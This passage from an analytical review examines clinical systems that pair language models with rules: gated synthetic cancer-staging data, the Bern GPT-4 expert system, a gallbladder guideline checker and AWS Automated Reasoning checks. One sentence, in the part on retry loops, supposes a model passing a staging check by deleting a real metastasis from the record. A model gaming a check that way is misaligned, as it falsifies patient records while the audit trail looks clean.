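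The 24 ontology rejections seem at least as likely to have come from a temporary fault in the annotation service as from records with no medical terms. A record fails only if the service finds no SNOMED CT term in it, and admitted records averaged about 30 terms per 100 words. The 24 rejected records described lung cancer patients and had complete tumour-type fields. All 576 records that Llama generated for the three runs with no gate or a partial gate had passed the check. Challa and colleagues attribute those perfect scores to the schema, which requires tumour codes, but the rejected records met the same schema.

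Stricter gates also did not raise the density of SNOMED CT terms, which stayed between 29.7 and 29.9 per 100 words in the three gated runs without retrieval. Challa and colleagues sensibly warn against using this density to measure quality, because a record can be full of correct terms and still list the wrong stage for a patient with metastasis.

### Adding medical literature to the prompt

In the third study, the program searched about 2,000 PubMed abstracts on lung cancer and put two relevant ones into each prompt. All of GPT-4o's records passed the gate with or without the abstracts. With them, Llama's pass rate rose from 87.5 to 100 percent, and ClinicalCamel's fell from 22.9 to 13.8 percent.

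Llama's 12.5-point gain comes entirely from the 24 strange rejections. Its records passed the ontology check in three other runs that used no abstracts, so retrieval may not have helped at all.

The averages also make ClinicalCamel's result look clearer than it is. From run 85 onward, 75 runs in a row produced no recognised terms. The program cycles through the same 32 combinations, so by then it had requested each one at least twice. Challa and colleagues suspect a limit on prompt length or a problem with the template. All 22 admitted records must come from the first 85 runs, a pass rate of 26 percent, which is slightly better than without abstracts. Retrieval did some harm even before the breakdown, because many of those early records contained unusually few medical terms. Still, a software fault would explain the sudden change better than the content of the abstracts. Testing retrieval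 separately for each generator is good advice in either case.

### Scores on real reports

To test whether cleaner training data produced a better model, Challa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on the admitted records from each of the five conditions. Each run took about a minute. They then had each version extract T, N and M from real reports in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US collection of tumour data. The two test sets contained 737 lung cancer reports and 3,161 reports on various cancers.

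They scored the results with macro-F1. For a single value such as T3, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's T3 answers that are right and the share of true T3 reports it finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all the values, so rare ones count as much as common ones. If 95 of 100 patients are M0, a model that always answers M0 is 95 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.49.

| Checks applied | Records admitted | Lung: T | Lung: N | Lung: M | Various: T | Various: N | Various: M |
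| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 512 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Structure | 361 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Structure and ontology | 360 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| All three | 340 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| All three, with retrieval | 310 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The full gate without retrieval scored higher than no gate in five of the six columns, but never by more than 0.07. On the lung reports, no version was more accurate than always giving the most common answer. On the various cancers, every version, including the one trained on ungated records, was far more accurate than that baseline for T, at 0.59 to 0.62 against 0.35.

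Challa and colleagues trained each version only once, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the gate from chance. In the run with structure and ontology checks, the ontology check rejected nothing, so the training set was produced the same way as in the run with the structure check alone. The results of these two runs still differ by 0.08 for N on both sets of reports. That difference is a rough measure of chance, and it is larger than any gain from the full gate.

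This also undermines Challa and colleagues' cautious suggestion that ontology checks help a model recognise affected lymph nodes in other cancers. The gate in the last row included the same check, and the N score on various cancers there was only 0.55.

Gating may still help slightly. The gated sets had about a third fewer records, so better quality may have made up for the smaller number. A fairer test would train on equal numbers of records and repeat the training several times.

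### Why valid records did not help more

The test measured how well a model extracted T, N and M, while both staging rules concern the overall stage. A wrong overall stage in a training record would probably do little harm to a model that only has to extract T, N and M.

The narratives may have been a bigger problem. On 62 synthetic records held back from training, macro-F1 was 0.97 for M but only 0.48 to 0.56 for T and 0.59 to 0.62 for N. The program had chosen T and N before the language model wrote each text, so a reader should have been able to recover them from a clear narrative. A few hundred training records may not have been enough, but many of the narratives may also have been vague about their labels or inconsistent with them, which the gate could not have detected.

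The mix of patients was also unrealistic because the program used all 32 combinations equally. Half the synthetic patients had metastases, while most patients in the real reports did not, so a model trained on the synthetic records will tend to find advanced cancer too often. The even mix was useful for comparing gates and gives the model more examples of rare stages, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary patients.

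Real reports also differ from synthetic ones. *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (2026) excluded some TCGA lung reports because they were too poorly scanned. Most TCGA patients were also diagnosed before the eighth edition of the staging rules took effect in 2018. A six-centimetre lung tumour was T2 under earlier editions but is T3 under the eighth, so a model that applied the newer rule correctly could be marked wrong.

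Training on real reports seems to work much better. Challa and colleagues cite a macro-F1 above 0.90 for *Automated Pathologic TN Classification Prediction and Rationale Generation*, which used 3,216 real lung cancer reports. Those reports were cleaner than TCGA's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the difference from 0.4 is very large. In *Generalizable and automated classification of TNM stage from pathology reports*, Kefeli, Berkowitz and colleagues (2024) trained a staging model on public TCGA reports from about 7,000 patients with 23 types of cancer, so researchers already have an alternative to synthetic text for common cancers. In *Large language models to extract cancer staging data from clinical documentation*, Abhyankay, Rao and colleagues (2026) at the health data company Truveta report extracting 2.7 million staging records from over 2.1 million clinical notes.

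Challa and colleagues conclude that the next improvement has to come from the generator. They propose prompts based on real pathology reports and records that follow a patient over time, as doctors revise the stage.

### The earlier result for the whole pipeline

These findings seem to conflict with an earlier manuscript on the same pipeline, presumably by the same group, which was under anonymous review in 2026. According to Challa and colleagues' summary of that manuscript, synthetic records that had passed the gate improved how well T was extracted from real notes, and the trained model recognised rare stages that untrained models never identified.

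Both results can be right because the studies made different comparisons. The earlier manuscript compared a model trained on gated records with models that had no such training, while the newer study compares training on gated records with training on ungated ones. If most of the benefit comes from seeing any examples of the task, the whole pipeline will look effective in the first comparison even if the gate contributes almost nothing.

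The new scores support this explanation. A model that gave every lung patient the same T value could not score above 0.25 for macro-F1, because it would get zero for three of the four values. All five versions scored at least 0.40, so they must have recognised some of the less common stages, and the version trained on ungated records did so about as well as the others. However, the newer study didn't include an untrained model for comparison, so it's unclear how much of this ability Llama 3 8B already had.

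### Reasons for rejection and their price

When the gate rejects a record, it can report the exact reason. The invalid record above fails because M1 requires stage IV, which anyone can check by reading two fields. As with the drug-design gate, the rule doesn't explain why the language model wrote stage IIIC. For an admitted record, the gate reports only that it passed all three checks.

Some of the required content is never checked. To pass the structure check, each record must have an entry for health equity factors, so the language model has to make one up for every patient. Challa and colleagues did not examine whether these entries reproduce social biases, and they warn researchers not to use such records to study disparities without an audit.

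The full gate's main drawback is lost coverage, as it discarded 172 of 512 records, or one in three. The gate tests finished records, although Challa and colleagues describe it as working during generation, so a rejected record takes as much work to generate as an admitted one. With ClinicalCamel, a developer would need more than four attempts for each usable record. The gate rejected none of GPT-4o's records, although GPT-4o's total excludes 64 calls that returned nothing. The rejections did not make any stage scarce, since T, N and M remained almost perfectly balanced in every training set.

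Enforcing the rules while the model writes would waste fewer records. GPT-4o's forced JSON output already enforces the format this way. Challa and colleagues want to try the same with the ontology and staging rules, and expect it to produce more usable records but not more valid ones. Someone would still have to write the rules for each type of cancer and keep them current. The gate Challa and colleagues published in August 2026 applies the eighth edition of the staging rules, which Version 9 had replaced more than a year and a half earlier.

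## A rule-based expert system that reads reports through GPT-4

An expert system produces an answer by applying if-then rules that specialists wrote by hand, whereas a gate only admits or rejects what a language model has written. The rules need structured facts instead of prose, so researchers have begun to use language models to extract these facts from text. On the dialysis ward, the model would extract Tuesday's fall in blood pressure from the notes, and a rule from the hospital's protocol would produce the recommendation to remove fluid more slowly, so the doctor would know that the recommendation came from the protocol. Such systems have very high published accuracy, but most of the tests were small or favoured the system, and the chain of rules explains only what happens after the model has read the text.

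### The Bern system

At the University of Bern, Prenosil, Weitzel and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports*, connected GPT-4 to an expert system for prostate cancer. It reads reports on PET/CT scans, which combine X-ray images with a map of where a radioactive tracer has collected in the body. The work has three stages:

1. GPT-4 reads the report and extracts candidate facts, such as the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a marker in the blood.
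2. A semantic integration platform connects GPT-4 to the expert system. "PSA 0.4" and "a prostate-specific antigen of 0.4 ng/ml", for instance, have to become the same statement before a rule can use them.
3. The expert system checks the candidate facts against medical rules and assigns the final labels. The same facts always give the same labels, and the system records the chain of reasoning behind each one.

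The researchers ran the system on 206 consecutive reports and extracted 26 items from each, or 5,356 in total. They then used the results to determine whether the patient qualified for a study, whether the cancer had come back, and what the PSA level was. Physicians supplied the reference answers, and an adjudicator who did not know where each answer came from reviewed the disagreements.

| | Study inclusion (F1) | Recurrence (F1) | Correct PSA values |
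| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.63 | 0.95 | 96.6% |
| Physicians | 1.00 | 0.99 | 98.1% |
| GPT-4 with the expert system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The big difference is in study inclusion. The hybrid system also got its facts from GPT-4, so GPT-4 must have been able to find most of them in the reports. When GPT-4 worked alone, it probably made its mistakes in applying the inclusion criteria, which rules do well.

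The PSA results are closer. They correspond to seven errors in 206 reports for GPT-4, four for the physicians and none for the hybrid. The difference between four errors and none could easily be due to chance, and a system with a true error rate of 1.5 percent would make no errors in 206 reports about 4 percent of the time. Prenosil and colleagues fairly conclude that the hybrid matched the physicians on these reports, but the results don't show that it never makes errors.

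Rules also can't correct a fact that is wrong but medically possible. If GPT-4 extracted a patient's PSA level from an earlier visit, the expert system would accept the value, and the audit trail would show every step from it to a false conclusion. A doctor would find the error only by checking the report.

The system also screens reports for names and other identifiers to prevent these details from leaving the hospital by accident. It caught both reports in which the researchers had deliberately left identifiers. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a filter that misses half of such reports would still catch both a quarter of the time.

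*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, a systematic review by Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), reports that the Bern system's rules took 18 months of expert effort. The same sentence gives the system's accuracy as 99.5 percent, but elsewhere the review gives that figure for a system that diagnoses sleep disorders, so the 18 months may also be misattributed. If the 18 months is right and means one specialist working full time, the rules took about 2,500 hours. If a doctor needs ten minutes to extract the same data from a report by hand, the rules would save time only after about 15,000 reports, and later if anyone had to update them.

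### Newer models on similar reports

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might follow written criteria well enough to make the expert system unnecessary. Speicher, Demirkol and colleagues (2026), in *Automated PROMISE V2 Scoring from PSMA PET/CT Reports Using Large Language Models*, tested five newer models on 126 German reports of prostate cancer scans. The task differed from the one in Bern. Each model had to assign a score under PROMISE, a version of the T, N and M values for prostate scans, and the score counted as correct only if all three values were right.

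The researchers put the scoring rules in the prompt and did not use an expert system. A short version of about 250 words outlined the categories. A long version of about 2,000 words added detailed decision rules, including which category takes priority and what to do when two parts of a report conflict.

| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 78.6% |
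| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% | 80.2% |
| Grok 4 | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 86.5% |

With the long prompt, DeepSeek scored 55 more reports correctly, so its main problem had been that it lacked the rules. An expert system would probably have helped it in much the same way. GPT-5.4 gained only three reports. Most of its remaining errors concerned the local tumour, whose extent it underestimated in 21 reports and overestimated in three. Speicher and colleagues suggest that radiologists often describe this extent in nuanced language instead of stating it outright. If so, an expert system would not have fixed these errors, because the model would have given it the wrong facts.

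Some of the errors may have arisen because the specialists who set the correct scores looked at the scans as well as the reports, while the models had only the text. The task was also harder than the one in Bern, so the results don't show that newer models read reports less accurately than GPT-4 did there. They do suggest that reading reports remains an unsolved problem, even with better models.

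Speicher and colleagues also excluded the most difficult reports, 52 of the original 178, because the findings were ambiguous or the reporting unclear. A hospital has to deal with those patients too. If it used Gemini for the 126 clear reports and left the others to its doctors, it would get a correct automatic score for 109 of the 178 patients, or 61 percent. Someone would first have to sort the clear reports from the unclear ones, as the specialists did in this study.

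A language model may not be needed when the wording of reports is highly standardised. Speicher and colleagues cite work by Dennstädt and colleagues in which simple text patterns extracted a standard category from breast imaging reports correctly 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for language models.

Asking the model to explain its score is a poor substitute for rules. In *Can chatGPT-4o reliably standardize PSMA PET/CT and PET/MRI reports*, GPT-4o assigned the right tumour category for only 57.7 percent of PET/CT reports, but raters found its explanations highly plausible. A doctor who judged the categories by those explanations would have trusted many wrong categories.

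### From a sentence to a conclusion

*Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* (Ekingen and Ucdal, 2026) includes a complete trace from a similar system. The system handles acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, using rules from the Tokyo Guidelines 2018. A program extracts findings from a case description, matches them to terms in the guidelines and applies the rules. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash also each read the case and suggest an answer.

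The example patient is a 72-year-old woman who has had severe pain in the right upper abdomen for four days. The question is what her first treatment should be. The table lists the main steps of the trace.

| Finding in the description | Rule | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass in the right upper abdomen | Any one local sign is enough | Local inflammation |
| Temperature of 39.2 °C | Above 38 °C | Systemic inflammation |
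| Gallbladder wall 8 mm thick | 4 mm or more | Typical imaging finding |
| The three conclusions above | All three present | Definite acute cholecystitis |
| Drug needed to maintain blood pressure, creatinine of 2.4, platelets at 89,000, confusion | Dysfunction of any one organ system | Grade III (severe) |
| Grade III, high surgical risk | Support the organs and drain the gallbladder urgently | Drainage now, surgery after recovery |

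A doctor can use this trace to predict what would change the grade. If the patient's creatinine were normal, she would still be Grade III, because the rule needs only one failing organ system and three others would still be failing. If she had none of the four signs, she would drop to Grade II, because her white cell count of 22,400 is above that grade's limit of 18,000. The doctor could not make such exact predictions from a language model's account of its reasoning.

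The trace also contains a small reading error. It lists tenderness in the right upper abdomen, but according to the description the tenderness was diffuse. This does no harm here because the mass alone satisfies the rule. In a patient with no other local sign, the same error could lead to a diagnosis that the criteria do not support, and a doctor would find it only by comparing the trace with the original text, not by checking the rules.

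In this system, however, a language model makes the final choice, using another prompt that contains the two suggested answers and the results of the rule check. The final confidence of 0.955 is the average of the two models' stated confidences, 0.96 and 0.95. So the trace faithfully explains the grade, but it may not explain the recommended treatment. In the Bern system, the expert system assigns the labels, so its trace covers the whole path from the extracted facts to the answer.

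### Thirty questions about the gallbladder

Ekingen and Ucdal compared the system with 30 physicians on 30 multiple-choice questions. The system answered 29 correctly, or 96.7 percent. The ten general surgeons averaged 82.3 percent, the ten gastroenterologists 78.7 percent and the ten emergency physicians 71.0 percent.

This comparison is largely circular as evidence of medical skill. Three senior doctors set the correct answers using the Tokyo Guidelines. The system's rules came from the same guidelines, whose thresholds were also in the prompts to both language models. One of the three doctors also checked the rules before the test. The result therefore measures how closely each side agreed with the guidelines, and the physicians had to answer without consulting them or any other reference material.

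It still has some practical value. In 14 answers, physicians graded a moderate case as mild, often because they overlooked the threshold for symptom duration or white cell count, which a rule-based program would apply every time. Ekingen and Ucdal cite studies in which hospitals followed the guidelines only 45 to 78 percent of the time. They also limit their claim to agreement with guidelines and say this does not mean the system is better than physicians in general. A fairer test would let the physicians use the guidelines, or judge both sides by outcomes in real patients.

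The circularity is also only partial, because only 13 of the 30 questions were about acute cholecystitis. The others covered conditions such as gallbladder polyps, cancer and complications after surgery. The system had a separate set of rules for some of these, including the last two.

The rules probably did not produce much of the system's lead. GPT-5.2 and Gemini agreed on 27 questions and were right on all of them, so either model alone would have scored at least 90 percent, well above the average for any group of physicians. The rule check and the final choice could affect only the other three questions, and the system got two of those right.

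The check did catch two bad suggestions. One model graded a case as mild although the white cell count was above 18,000, and one recommended immediate surgery for an unstable patient with severe disease. The threshold in the first case was in the model's prompt, which shows that even a recent model can fail to apply a rule it has just received, an error that a program comparing two numbers would not make.

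The system got one question wrong, about a 58-year-old man with moderate disease, heart failure and kidney disease. It recommended early surgery, but the panel preferred to drain the gallbladder first and operate later. Under the guidelines, the choice depends on whether the patient is at high risk from surgery, and he was a borderline case. Both models had graded the disease correctly and recognised the risk, but the final step gave more weight to the benefits of operating early. Ekingen and Ucdal call this a value judgment.

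A stricter rule might still have prevented it. The recommended option was surgery "within 72 h", but the man had already had symptoms for longer than that. If the limit runs from the start of symptoms, as it does in the system's rule for mild disease, the recommendation was impossible to carry out.

Ekingen and Ucdal note that the system's confidence in this answer was 0.724, below the average of 0.931 for correct answers, and suggest using low confidence as a warning. That seems sensible, but the 0.724 is hard to interpret because it is again the average of the two models' confidence, and here the models chose different answers. One of the two averaged figures therefore measures confidence in an answer the system did not give.

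Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. It gives the physicians' total number of errors as 172, but the errors of the three groups add up to 204, the number that fits their accuracy. The system made one error, on a patient with acute cholecystitis, yet the breakdown by disease shows one error for cancer and another for complications after surgery. These inconsistencies don't overturn the main result, but they are a reason to wait for a replication.

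### One eye patient and 99 invented reports

Two papers from July 2026 examine hybrid systems for paperwork, where mistakes are less dangerous and a hospital might try them first. *Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one for age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness that requires repeated injections into the eye. A language model extracts diagnoses, measurements and treatments from the records. The system then checks each field against 37 logical constraints and accepts, flags or rejects it. These checks can detect, for example, a procedure code that does not fit the diagnosis.

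The system reportedly reached 98.3 percent accuracy on clinical items and 96.7 percent on administrative ones, had no insurance claims rejected, and cut documentation time from 25 minutes per visit to 3.2. Wang and colleagues estimate a saving of about 7 US dollars per visit. But all 24 documents came from one hospital network in Zhuhai, China, and concerned a single patient who had three injections over three months. The researchers compared only a fifth of the documents, about five, in detail with the experts' annotations. One error in 60 fields would give 98.3 percent accuracy.

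The published article also gives the statistics on agreement between the experts as the placeholders "K1" and "K2", yet describes them as substantial agreement. The title calls this an implementation study, but the text more accurately describes it as a test of technical feasibility. The study is evidence that such a system can be built, but it offers very little evidence of how well the system would work for a second patient.

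In *Opportunities and challenges in automated coding of electronic health records*, Paoli, Lanza and colleagues (2026) wanted to assign standard diagnosis and procedure codes for rare-disease registries. They used 99 synthetic reports in Italian and based them on occupational medicine because the coding system, ICD-9-CM, covers rare diseases poorly. The study therefore provides little evidence about rare diseases themselves.

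Paoli and colleagues' system runs a rule-based program and three language models side by side. A fourth language model reviews the codes from the other three and removes those that look wrong. The final list combines the remaining codes with every code from the rule-based program. The researchers let the program add codes but not remove any, because its rules do not cover the whole coding system.

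The system found 70.5 percent of the diagnosis codes that an expert panel considered correct and 78.3 percent of the procedure codes. However, the diagnosis codes it produced were more often correct, at 81 percent (213 of 264) compared with 72 percent (155 of 215) for procedures. These figures may be too high, because the experts started from the system's codes instead of coding the reports independently, and people tend to accept a suggestion that looks reasonable.

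The system attaches the relevant words of the report to each code, which makes some errors easy to see. In one case, the report mentioned only a road accident, but the system chose the code for an accident that injured the driver. In another, it coded a damaged disc in the lower spine as one with spinal cord involvement, which the report did not mention. A rule that rejected any code more specific than its source text would address both errors, but no rule in this system can do that. The attached words also can't help with codes that the system missed.

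### The trade-off across 21 studies

The review by Gorenshtein and colleagues covers papers published up to January 2026 on systems that combine a language model with rules, an ontology or another symbolic part at the time of use. The reviewers screened 3,166 records and kept 21 studies from 18 clinical settings, including the Bern study. They classify ten as retrospective, ten as experimental and one as methodological. Nine studies tested their system on independent data, and only three published enough for others to reproduce the work in full. The reviewers call for prospective studies that measure time saved, errors prevented and patient safety.

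They sort the systems by how much control the symbolic part has over the language model and report how much each type improved on its baseline.

| Role of the symbolic part | Median improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Processes the model's output without checking it | 9% |
| Supplies rules for the prompt | 16% |
| Supplies facts for the prompt | 26% |
| Checks the output and can reject it | 40% |

Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises as the symbolic component gets more authority. This is plausible, and the two suggestions that the gallbladder rules rejected illustrate why on a small scale. But the percentages are weak evidence because they compare different tasks, measures and baselines. The comparison uses the Bern system's 59 percent improvement in F1 for study inclusion, from 0.63 to 1.00. Its F1 for recurrence rose by 5 percent, from 0.95 to 1.00.

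That choice matters a lot in such a small group. The reviewers' median of 40 percent and their range for the last type fit four studies in their table, with improvements of 5, 20, 59 and 61 percent. If those are the four, replacing Bern's 59 with 5 would lower the median to about 13 percent and move the type with the most authority down to third place.

The review is also inconsistent about the quality of the studies. The text rates all 21 at high risk of bias, mainly because of weaknesses in their analysis, but the table rates 15 of them at low risk. The reasons given in the table for Bern's low rating are that deterministic logic reduces the risk of random error and that the audit trail is complete. Those are properties of the system and don't affect whether the study tested it fairly. The review is a preprint, so a later version may resolve the conflict.

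The systems with the most authority work in a loop. The language model gives an answer, a program checks it against the rules, and if it fails, the model tries again with a list of the violations. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system gives no answer. If each attempt independently had a 70 percent chance of passing, three attempts would leave 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, of cases undecided. The loop recovers most of the coverage that a simple gate would lose. However, a model that learns that "metastasis" conflicts with "stage III" can satisfy the rule by deleting a real metastasis, and the record then passes with no violation in its audit trail.

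These repeated attempts take time and money. Gorenshtein and colleagues report delays of 2 to 88 seconds per query and, in one study, a hundredfold increase in cost. They attribute the delays to the Bern system, although their table gives the 88 seconds for a different system, tested on 20 eye cases. Rules can also make a system cheaper. In a study of 197,761 clinical notes, 99 rules selected which notes to send to GPT-4o. This cut calls to the model by 70 percent without missing any relevant notes.

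The review expresses the trade-off as a formula for the usefulness of a design p,

U(p) = expected accuracy − λ₁ × delay − λ₂ × computing cost,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that depend on the setting. An emergency department would give delay a large weight, and a research registry that runs overnight could set it close to zero. The formula has no term for the cases that a system leaves undecided or for the time that specialists spend on the rules. Both can matter more than a minute's delay. For the Bern system, 18 months of expert work would probably cost far more than the computing.

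Upkeep adds to that work. The studies mentioned outdated knowledge most often, in eight of the 21. The next most common problem, in seven, was failing to connect words in a text to the right concept. For example, one system for liver disease could not interpret "liver gunk", which a doctor would probably understand from the context.

In about a third of the studies, a language model helped build the knowledge base. This saves specialists time but can introduce the model's mistakes into the part that people are supposed to trust. One such project, on sepsis, produced the claim that exercise causes sepsis. Specialists would then have to check the rules instead of writing them, which is also a concern with Amazon's logical checks for chatbot answers.

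## Amazon's logic checks on chatbot answers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks as part of Bedrock, its platform for building applications on language models. A company uploads a policy, such as a staff handbook. A language model drafts logical rules from it, and people correct them. The software then tests a chatbot's answers against the rules. AWS advertises an accuracy of up to 99 percent. In a test by its own researchers, the checks seldom approved a wrong answer, but they approved only about one in seven of the right ones.

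### From a handbook to a verdict

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), most of them at AWS, describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. An, Bayless and colleagues report newer results in a revised version with the same title. The work has four steps:

1. A language model reads the policy in sections and writes variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic. The program then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.
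2. People review the rules, either in SMT-LIB or in English sentences built from fixed templates. They can also write test questions and state the verdict they expect.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises, which are the facts it takes for granted, and a claim that should follow from them.
4. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, tests the claim against the rules.

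The solver looks for a situation in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. If there is none, the claim is valid. If there is no situation in which the claim is true, it is invalid. If the solver finds both kinds of situation, the rules don't settle the question, and the verdict is "satisfiable". Writing M for the rules, P for the premises and C for the claim, the first two conditions are

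M ∧ P ⊨ C (valid) and M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C (invalid),

where ⊨ means "guarantees" and ¬ means "not". Before either test, the solver checks whether the premises contradict the rules, in which case the verdict is "impossible". The order matters because anything follows from a contradiction, so a policy that contradicted itself could otherwise prove every answer valid.

A solver is most useful when several conditions interact. In An and colleagues' example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can afford a park ticket in the low season. The usual senior discount brings the price to $35.75, so the chatbot says no. The researchers asked two Claude models to judge this answer, and both agreed with it. But the park also sells $1 credits for 60 cents each. Using them reduces the senior discount, but 15 credits still bring the total down to $35.34. The solver found this combination and returned it as a counterexample.

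### A question about parental leave

The product's documentation, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, gives a rule under which full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The arrow at the start means "if the first part is true, so is the second". Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months at the company asks if they are eligible for parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The translation has two premises, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and one claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. Both conditions of the rule hold, so the claim must be true and the answer is valid.

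Suppose the chatbot also says yes to someone who started three months ago. With this rule alone, that answer would be satisfiable rather than invalid. The rule states who is eligible but leaves open whether anyone else is, so the solver can construct an employee who qualifies in some other way. People who read "employees with over a year of service get parental leave" assume that others don't, but the logic needs a second rule to exclude them. With both rules in place, the verdicts are as follows.

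| What the employee reports | Chatbot's answer | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | Valid |
| Full-time, 3 months | Eligible | Invalid |
| 18 months, nothing about hours | Eligible | Satisfiable |
| Full-time and also part-time | Eligible | Impossible |

An answer can also be ambiguous in English. Suppose a manager asks whether Maria, who works full-time, can take parental leave, and the chatbot replies, "Yes. Maria joined after Sofia, and she has been here for 18 months." If "she" is Maria, the answer is valid. If "she" is Sofia, Maria has been there for less than 18 months, possibly 12 or less, so the answer is only satisfiable.

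If two of the three language models choose Maria and one chooses Sofia, the first reading has a confidence of 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default all three must agree, so the system reports an ambiguous translation and returns both readings. The chatbot can then replace "she" with a name. The solver compares the meaning of the translations, so their wording can differ. It would treat "more than 12 months" and "at least 13 months" as equivalent, since the variable holds only whole months.

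### How often an approval was right

An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents with answers from human annotators. They kept 377 valid answers and created 186 that were not valid, mostly by removing a necessary condition or reversing the answer. Fourteen of the 186 came from questions that the documents can't answer. The system processed all 563 examples three times, using rules that nobody had corrected, and produced 1,689 verdicts.

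When three translations had to agree, 94.4 percent of the answers the system marked valid were valid, but it recognised only 14.9 percent of all valid answers. With a single translation, the figures were 92.2 and 28.0 percent. The table scales both results to 100 answers, of which 67 are valid.

| Per 100 answers | One translation | Three that agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid and approved | 18.8 | 10.0 |
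| Not valid but approved | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Valid but not approved | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| Not valid and not approved | 31.4 | 32.4 |

Fewer right answers now pass, because all three models have to translate them correctly. A translation error can let a wrong answer pass only if all three models make equivalent errors, which should be rarer than all three being correct. Suppose each model independently translates an answer correctly 70 percent of the time and makes one particular mistake 10 percent of the time. All three would be correct 34 percent of the time and share that mistake 0.1 percent of the time.

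In the test, right approvals fell by 47 percent, much as in this example, but wrong approvals fell by only 63 percent instead of almost disappearing. The models probably misread some of the same sentences. Some wrong approvals may also come from mistakes in the rules. Repeated translation can't catch these mistakes because the solver checks all three translations against the same rules.

The evidence that agreement makes an approval more trustworthy is therefore weak. The improvement from 92.2 to 94.4 percent could be due to chance, and in the earlier test by Bayless and colleagues on 522 examples, the figure fell from 93.8 to 92.6 percent. In both tests, requiring agreement reduced the number of wrong approvals, mainly by reducing the total number of approvals.

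### The advertised 99 percent

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), when the product went on general sale, and still advertised up to 99 percent in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In the published test, the checks recognised 15 of every 100 correct responses, but a customer could easily take the advertised figure to mean that they recognise 99.

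The advertised figure probably refers to what the researchers call soundness,

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals)/(all answers),

which is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 percent. By this measure, a checker that approved nothing would score 100 percent. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4 percent. A checker that approved everything would have scored 67 percent.

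An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards a system for abstaining, and they also report the share of valid answers the system recognises. They chose soundness because their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how often a conversation will end in a wrong approval. That is sensible for the company running the chatbot, but an employee who has just read an approved answer about her leave wants to know how likely that answer is to be right, and the 94.4 percent is the better guide to that.

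A language model that judges answers directly, without any logic, is a strong competitor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning recognised 55.0 percent of the valid answers, and 92.7 percent of its approvals were right. Its soundness, at 97.1 percent, was lower than that of Amazon's system because it approved far more answers, 49 of them wrongly. Discarding four-fifths of the model's approvals at random would raise its soundness to 99.4 percent, leaving 10 wrong approvals and about 127 right ones. Amazon's system made 10 wrong approvals and 169 right ones. The logic therefore did better than random discarding, but much of its high soundness came from approving so few answers.

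The checks may be more reliable in practice than in the test, because a third of the test answers were faulty and a good chatbot makes fewer mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and the system performed as it did in the test, it would approve about 142 right answers and one wrong one. This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to catch as the artificial ones in the test, but An and colleagues warn that they may not be.

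### Where errors enter

The solver reaches a wrong conclusion only if the rules or the translation contain an error. It can run out of time on difficult arithmetic, in which case it gives no verdict.

Some ambiguities are already in the policy. In a case study, Ryanair's refund policy offered a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours but didn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it. Translating the policy into logic can't resolve this ambiguity, because only the airline can decide what it meant.

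Other errors arise when the language model turns the policy into rules. Ryanair's document first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel although their flight operated, and lists exceptions later. The model wrote the refusal as a rule without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding that she could have a refund, the system labelled the premises impossible and displayed the two conflicting rules. A reviewer could see the mistake immediately, which is an advantage over a language model that judges the answer without explicit rules.

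AWS's own parental leave example can produce a subtler error. The documentation recommends defining `tenureMonths` as the number of complete months worked. An employee who has been there for 12 months and three weeks has worked for more than 12 months, but her `tenureMonths` is only 12, so the rule doesn't cover her. If the reviewer has added the rule that nobody else is eligible, the solver will prove that the correct answer, that she is eligible, is invalid.

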